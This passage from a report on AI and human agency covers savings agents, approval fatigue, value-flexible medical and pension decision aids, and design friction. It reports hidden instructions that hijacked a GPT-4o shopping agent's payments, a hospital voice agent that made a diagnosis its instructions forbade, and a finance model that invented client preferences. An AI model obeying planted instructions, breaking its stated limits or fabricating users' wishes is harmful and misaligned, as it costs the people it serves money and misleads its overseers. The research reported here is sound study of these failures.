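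*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, found a different weakness. It simulated a market in which customers' AI agents searched for businesses such as restaurants and home-repair firms, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. All the models tended strongly to accept the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer. If savings agents behaved like this, a bank offering 4% interest could win a customer over one offering 5% by answering first.

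Customers also did worse when their agents had more options. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, a score of customers' gains fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with GPT-5 and from 1,800 to 600 with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers then let some businesses cheat, using methods from fake credentials to hidden instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. With GPT-4o, the strongest hidden instructions redirected every payment to the cheating business.

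These were simulations using models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced. The first-offer problem also looks fairly easy to reduce by requiring an agent to collect several offers before accepting one. People, too, click on the first result and fall for fake reviews. But a person who takes the first offer knows she didn't look further, whereas an agent's owner is likely to assume that it compared all the offers.

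An experiment with real goods suggests that people may not notice when their AI agent gets them worse deals than a stronger one would. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals, worth a little over $4,000 in total, without asking the employees for approval. When some people had a stronger model and others a weaker one, the stronger agents got better prices by two to three dollars an item. People with weaker agents still rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents rated theirs. The sums were small and the participants worked for the company that made the agents, but a saver with a mediocre agent could easily be as content as one with a better agent.

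### Approving each step or setting limits once

Someone who doesn't trust an agent may feel safest approving every transaction. This works if there are few requests and each one shows what is at stake. If the agent had asked the woman with the boiler, "Move £1,800 to an account paying 5%?", she would probably have said yes. She might well have said no to "Lock up £1,800 for 30 days and leave yourself £200?" Both questions describe the same transfer, and if she said yes to either, the record would show that a human approved it.

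The best evidence on repeated approval comes from programming, where people have used agents longest. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't prove that people stopped reading them. But someone who approves 13 of every 14 requests will find it hard to stay alert for a request they should refuse.

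Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving everything to watching and stepping in, or in Mills's terms, from approver to observer. This is encouraging for standing permissions, but while programmers can usually see when code fails and restore an earlier version, a saver can't do either with a 30-day account.

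A person who gives an agent standing permission to spend money has real control if she could bear the largest loss it can cause before she notices. That loss is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days between her checks. If the agent can pay out £50 a day and she checks the record monthly, she risks about £1,500. Checking weekly reduces this to £350. If she knows she won't check that often, a limit of about £12 a day has roughly the same effect. This estimate holds only if the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't take on debts or sign contracts that cost more later.

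Her circumstances may also change after she gives permission. If she loses her job in March, an agent still following January's instructions will keep locking up money she needs for rent. If the permission expired every six months, the agent would have to request it again, and she might actually read a request that came so rarely.

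## Designing AI so that each person's values steer the decision

A saver can set limits for an AI agent because she knows roughly what her money is for. A patient who has just learned she has cancer may not yet know how much nausea she would accept for an extra year of life, but software can't rank her treatments without an assumption about that trade-off. In response to Watson, McDougall proposed "value-flexible" design, in which the ranking of treatments depends on what the patient wants.

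### From forecasts to a ranking

A value-flexible system could work in five steps:

1. It forecasts what each option would probably lead to, from medical or financial evidence alone.
2. It asks the person how much each of those results matters to her.
3. It combines the forecasts with her answers and ranks the options.
4. It shows how far her answers would have to move before the order changed.
5. It asks whether she agrees with the result, and returns to step 2 if she doesn't.

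In the earlier example, treatment B's total was 3.6. Treatment A gives five years, so it beats B only if the patient rates life under A above 0.72 (3.6 ÷ 5). Her screen might look like this:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years | 5 | 4 |
| What those years are like | Sick and tired on most days | Mostly well |
| Your rating of one year | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Years × rating | 3.0 | 3.6 |
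| What would change the order | A comes first if you rate it above 0.72 | |

A slider could let her move the 0.60 and watch the totals change. The screen should also show how uncertain the forecasts are, because a forecast error can matter as much as a change of mind. If A gave six years instead of five, the threshold would fall to 0.60 and the two treatments would tie.

Designers could easily leave out the last step. The patient who wants to see her granddaughter finish school in four and a half years might rate everything honestly, get B, and know at once that it is wrong for her, because none of the questions covered this goal. Her objection contains information the calculation lacked. If the software treats it as a mistake, her values have no more influence on the decision than they did with Watson, even though she filled in a questionnaire.

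Suppose a woman about to retire can use her pension savings to buy a guaranteed income of £10,000 a year, or leave them invested, with a 70% chance of £14,000 a year and a 30% chance of £6,000. The investment averages £11,600, so a system that ranks by average income puts it first. But she may care more about a pound she loses below £10,000 than about a pound she gains above it. Weighted by probability, the possible gain is £2,800 (0.7 × £4,000) and the possible loss is £1,200 (0.3 × £4,000). The guaranteed income is therefore the better choice for her if losing a pound matters more than about 2.3 times as much to her as gaining one.

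Very few people could state their own figure. A better screen would show them ten possible retirements, including three on £6,000, and ask what they would give up in those three. Someone who would give up a second holiday can probably take the risk, but someone who would give up heating probably can't.

### Ways of asking

Researchers have many methods for getting people to put weights on what matters to them. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomized trials of 43 of them. In some, people only list pros and cons or divide a budget of points. Others produce a number that can go directly into the table above. In a time trade-off, the patient says how much of her remaining life she would give up to spend the rest in full health. If she would give up 17 months of five years on treatment A, her rating is about 0.72. In a standard gamble, she chooses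 between life on A and a bet that brings either full health or immediate death. If she would accept up to a 28% risk of death, her rating is again 0.72.

The two methods can give different ratings, and it isn't obvious which is right. The same woman might give up 18 months, which makes her rating 0.70 and puts B first, but refuse any risk of death above 20%, which makes it 0.80 and puts A first.

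On average, exercises like these reduced the share of people whose choice went against their stated values by about four percentage points. The methods that did best calculated how well each option fitted people's answers and showed them the result. In one experiment, people imagined choosing between two operations for colon cancer. Rating what mattered to them made them feel less torn, but their choices matched their values better only when they also saw a calculation of how well each operation fitted their ratings. Some may simply have obeyed the calculation, which is another reason to ask people whether they agree with it.

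Basu found a similar pattern when he tried to make GPT-5.2 respond more to patients' values. Instructing the model to list those values before answering made its recommendations slightly less responsive. When it had to score each treatment against the values, five of eight recommendations moved in the right direction, up from four. One extra success could easily be chance, and Basu doubts that instructions alone will solve the problem.

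A more modest remedy is to disclose the model's own leanings. Basu describes a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, somewhat like nutrition labels on food. A single label per model might mislead, though, because leanings can vary between cases. When given no stated preference, GPT-5.2 scored 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case. A label also leaves the patient to correct for the leaning herself, which investors in the index-fund experiment failed to do.

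### What trials of decision aids have found

Patient decision aids offered much of this long before AI. They are pamphlets, videos or websites that explain a medical decision, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out what matters most to them. The latest review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, is Stacey, Lewis and colleagues' *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions.

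The most important outcome here is value congruence, the match between what a person cares about and what she chooses. Researchers measure it by asking what matters to her, checking that she understands the options, and seeing whether her choice fits her values. If a well-informed woman wants above all to avoid surgery, choosing physical therapy counts as a success, but choosing surgery does not, even if the operation goes well.

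People who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as those who received usual care to make an informed choice that fitted their values. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, reports only moderate confidence in this result because few of the trials measured it. The evidence that decision aids improve understanding is stronger. Knowledge scores rose by about 12 points out of 100, and people were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They regretted their decisions about as much as other patients did.

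Value congruence is a better measure of agency than survival because it can count a shorter life as a success if that is what the patient wanted. But it relies on the values she states, so if the questions pushed her toward an answer and she then chose accordingly, her choice would still count as a perfect match.

Two recent trials on worn-out joints show how much results can vary. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) studied 201 patients at a Texas clinic who were considering a knee replacement. Half got only educational material. The other half also answered questions about pain relief, time off for recovery and surgical risk, and saw a personal forecast from a model trained on more than 700,000 earlier knee replacements. In this second group, 91% got the treatment they preferred, compared with 76% in the first,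 and the score for the quality of the decision process was 84, compared with 71. The second group also reported less regret after six to nine months. Consultation length and the share of patients who had surgery were similar in both groups.

The trial can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the forecast. Both patients and surgeons knew who had the full aid. The group with the aid had much healthier knees after six to nine months, though not after three. It is hard to see how a better decision process alone could do that when both groups had surgery about equally often.

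In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result from Denmark. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons to use a decision-aid booklet during consultations or to carry on as usual. Among 581 patients with bad hips or knees, 43% of the booklet group and 44% of the other group were well informed and got the treatment they preferred. The booklet made consultations 3.9 minutes longer, which would add about 47 minutes to the day of a surgeon who sees 12 such patients.

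The booklet used no AI and gave general figures instead of personal forecasts. This might explain the difference from Texas, but so might the clinics or the patients. The Cochrane review also found that aids lengthened visits by about a minute and a half when doctors used them during the visit, and made no clear difference when patients used them beforehand. A hospital that wants to save its doctors' time therefore has some reason to let patients answer the questions at home, perhaps with a chatbot.

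### When a language model asks the questions

Ordinary chatbots did poorly at asking for missing information in HumanAgencyBench, so several teams have built chatbots designed mainly to ask questions. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tested one in a hospital emergency department, where a doctor may have only minutes to decide whether to put a stranger on a breathing machine. Their voice agent asked older patients five questions, beginning with "What does a good day look like for you?" Of 55 patients, 49 finished the conversation, which averaged four and a half minutes, and 46 found it acceptable. Patients felt nearly as well understood by the agent as by their doctors.

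The agent also invented a diagnostic statement, although its instructions forbade diagnosis. When some patients became tearful, it told them "I completely understand", a phrase that clinicians learn to avoid. The researchers traced the technical failures to a fault in how the software tracked the conversation, and saw no more of them after fixing it. They had no comparison group and did not test whether the answers changed the care patients received.

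Other studies are at a similar stage. *PreCare* (Chang, 2025) compared the usual online form for advance care planning to a website that has three AI assistants. People explored their values better and felt more confident with the assistants, but the study had only 12 participants. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) combined a questionnaire about preferences with treatment suggestions from OpenAI's o3 model. Three specialists rated the model's suggestions for ten cases. They gave acceptable ratings 97% of the time for acknowledging the patient's preferences, but only 60% of the time for factual consistency. Patients liked the questionnaire because it made them think before an appointment, and 52% answered "maybe" when asked whether the tool would help them choose a medicine.

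No two of those specialists recommended the same treatment in more than one of the ten cases. When experts differ that much, there is a strong case for letting the patient's preferences decide the treatment, but the disagreement also makes it hard to tell when the software is wrong.

Asking people about money may be harder than asking them about illness, because they often don't know the financial terms. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), participants read short descriptions of three imaginary investors and played them in conversation with a small language model. The model identified 70% of the investors' preferences correctly, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. For the investor who liked risk, it identified only 53%. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the model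 sometimes made up a preference when a participant's answers conflicted.

The participants then discussed four companies with the model and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, using a score of 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average score was 0.11 when the model had no information about the investor, 0.48 when it had identified the investor's preferences correctly, and −0.23 when it had not. So advice based on the wrong values can be worse than advice that isn't personalized at all. Participants trusted the personalized adviser about as much as the one with no information about them, so they were unlikely to notice a failure. The model is old and small by today's standards, and a newer one might detect more contradictions. Repeating the preferences back to the client before giving advice would be an easy precaution with any model.

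More fundamentally, the conversation may change the values it is meant to reveal. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 people in the United States, in which talking with a language model temporarily shifted their priorities toward personal concerns. If someone has a better job offer in another city but her partner wants to stay, a chatbot that presents both sides fairly and leaves the choice to her could still sway her decision by making her career matter a little more to her that evening. In the advance care planning study by Sim and colleagues, how a scenario was framed influenced 76% of the decisions.

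Human questioners cause such shifts too, and even asking people to reflect on their values can change their answers. The questions are still useful, because the usual alternative is a default that somebody else chose. But the shifts are a reason not to treat a single number from one conversation as the patient's real view. Software could ask again a few days later, in different words. If she rates life under A at 0.68 the first time and 0.76 the second, the two treatments are close, and she can reasonably choose between them on other grounds. A patient in an emergency department can't wait days to be asked again, so an earlier record of her values is more useful to her.

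### Explanations and warnings

Many developers have tried to help users by adding explanations to the software's output, for example by showing which facts counted most toward it or highlighting part of a scan. Buijsman and colleagues report that the common techniques have brought users little or no benefit. In tests, people who saw such explanations were no better at rejecting wrong outputs, accepting right ones, or predicting what the system would do with a new case.

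A plausible reason is that these explanations describe how the software reached its answer but not when to doubt it. A doctor may learn that the software based a ranking mainly on age and tumor size and still not know whether the ranking is reliable for her patient. The finding isn't evidence against decision aids, which explain the treatments rather than the software, or against giving reasons to refused borrowers, who need them to find mistakes in their files.

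Buijsman and colleagues would rather have the system warn its users when something may be wrong. One kind of warning appears when a case is unlike the system's training data. A tool trained on patients over sixty could flag a patient of thirty, and programmers already have methods for detecting such outliers. Another kind gives the user a fact that points to a different conclusion. NarxCare could mark which painkillers a veterinarian had prescribed, so that a doctor would see that the drugs on a suspicious record were for a dog.

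They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that these warnings improve decisions. If most alerts turn out to be needless, doctors will probably learn to click past them. The outlier warnings also detect only unusual data, so they can miss a patient's unusual wishes, which matters for agency. A woman of average age with a common tumor would trigger no warning, even if she cared about something that hardly any other patients mention.

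### Separate jobs, practice and pauses

Designers can give the person and the machine separate jobs rather than asking the person to catch the machine's mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues cite a Swedish breast screening study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in which AI replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The radiologist and the software read each scan independently, and a flag from either sent the woman for further checks. This found more cancers with less work for radiologists. The radiologists also stayed in practice because they read whole scans themselves rather than checking the software's answers. In a study of business consultants, by contrast, the quality of problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft.

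Acting whenever either the radiologist or the software flags a woman can add false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 3% of healthy women, and seldom the same ones, nearly 6% would get a worrying letter. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are worth one more early diagnosis, and women differ on that.

For decisions that depend on values, the natural way to divide the work is for software to forecast the outcomes, the patient to weigh them, and the doctor to check that the forecast and the weighing both make sense for that patient. But a doctor who leaves the conversation about values to a voice agent may get worse at having it herself, just as she might get worse at reading scans if she left them to software.

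When people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, similar to pilot training. No study has tested whether this works for people who use AI. The practice would take up working time, and patients might get a less accurate reading on days when the software was off. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes would avoid that risk to patients.

The last suggestion from Buijsman and colleagues is deliberate friction, a pause or question that makes people think before they go on. A treatment tool might ask the patient which option she leans toward before showing a ranking, and a pension website might wait a day before making an irreversible purchase. For AI agents, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes fixed checkpoints from pauses that the agent starts when it is unsure. Buijsman and colleagues hope friction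 will also help people notice when their values are drifting, though they say this needs more research.

Friction, such as extra questions or pauses, burdens some people more than others. An extra page of questions is a small nuisance to a healthy accountant with a laptop, but it may make someone give up if she is exhausted from chemotherapy or filling in the form on a cracked phone between shifts. Designers can limit the harm by saving pauses for steps that people can't reverse and by letting a relative or nurse help with the answers.

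### Whose values, and for how long

A value-flexible system takes its weights from each user, but its designers have already decided what it will ask about. Designers can try to improve those decisions with value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed. In its three kinds of investigation, designers work out whom a system will affect and which values are at stake, study what those people care about, and examine how technical features help or hinder those values. If IBM had asked patients what they wanted from cancer treatment, it would probably have found that disease-free survival was too narrow a goal for the whole list.

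Designers using this method usually look for values that most people share, so they can miss the same people that existing systems miss. Buijsman and colleagues want designers to prioritize those groups and to let systems adapt to individuals. They add that this adaptation has to be balanced against privacy, since it requires collecting information about each person's values.

Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, observe that patients tend to stress trust, compassion and fairness, while AI developers also care about scale and commercial interests. They offer clinicians a guide for discussing with patients whether to use AI in their care. It covers what the patient understands about her illness, what matters to her and the options, including those without AI. They had not yet tested it in practice.

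Values also change during a long illness. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, propose a design for software that people use for months, with four layers:

- **Coherence** keeps a consistent record of what happened and why the patient tried each treatment.
- **Continuity** follows up on unfinished plans and links them to her long-term goals.
- **Adaptation** revises the software's assumptions when her condition or priorities change.
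- **Agency** adjusts how much the software leads and how much she does.

Lin and colleagues give the example of endometriosis, a condition that can cause years of pelvic pain and affect fertility. A woman may most want pain relief at thirty and a pregnancy at thirty-two. If the software kept ranking treatments by the goal she gave it two years earlier, it would, like Watson, be using a hidden goal, in this case her own outdated answer. They therefore want the software to distinguish settled facts from guesses and to revisit the guesses. But a tentative conclusion in the record may still come to be treated as fact after the software has repeated it for a year.

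They also want the software to do less as the person gets better at managing alone. After a hospital stay for heart failure, it might check a patient's weight and medicines closely, then later help him read the pattern himself. One test of success would be whether he relies on it less while staying just as healthy. That aim is sensible for patients, but it could reduce revenue for a company that charges by the month. The framework is a proposal, and no trial has shown that it works.

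### People who would rather not, and institutions that won't

Some patients would rather leave the decision to their doctor. In the Cochrane review, decision aids made people 28% less likely to do so. The reviewers present this as a benefit, but it might not be one for a patient who had thought about it and wanted her doctor to choose. A screen could include a button that sends her answers to the doctor and asks the doctor to decide. She would still have to answer a few questions, but nearly everyone in Levinson's survey wanted at least that much say.

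The lack of incentives is a harder obstacle. Jayakumar and colleagues note that few clinics routinely use decision aids, despite decades of trials. Time is one reason, and money may be another. In the Danish trial, surgeons had scheduled 62% of the booklet group for surgery, compared with 84% of the other group. The groups may have differed from the start, but if the booklet caused part of that gap, a hospital that earns its income from operations would lose money by using it. Similarly, a company that takes a yearly percentage of invested savings earns less when a customer discovers that she prefers a guaranteed income.

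Regulators or public health systems could change this by paying for the extra minutes or by requiring firms to measure and publish value congruence. Firms would then have a reason to inflate the scores, perhaps by asking leading questions, so someone independent should do the measuring.

### What helps against a gatekeeper

Value-flexible design does very little for the nurse who wants a car loan. The lender can't let her choose the weights in its model, because every applicant would choose weights that got them approved. A decision aid could help her compare lenders or decide which route to recourse suits her life, but it can't increase the number of lenders willing to approve her. Value-flexible design does somewhat more for a patient whose insurer covers several treatments, since she can choose among those by her own values, though it can't help her get a treatment the insurer excludes.

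Warnings and a division of work between people and software are more useful here because they can correct errors even if the institution doesn't share the applicant's aims. A credit model could flag a nurse who recently moved from abroad as unlike the people in its training data and pass her file to a loan officer. Practicing without the software would help an insurer's doctors keep their ability to judge files themselves. These measures depend on the lender or insurer choosing to adopt them, or on a regulator with the power to require them.

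Value sensitive design could give patients and borrowers more influence, since it can bring them into the discussion before anyone sets the rules. But if an insurer consults patients and then keeps the same coverage criteria, those patients have no more influence over its decisions than before.

Prior authorization already creates plenty of friction for patients, as the Oklahoma farmer found. An insurer could shift some of it to its own reviewers by making them open the file and write a specific reason before the system accepts a denial, while letting them approve a request with one click.
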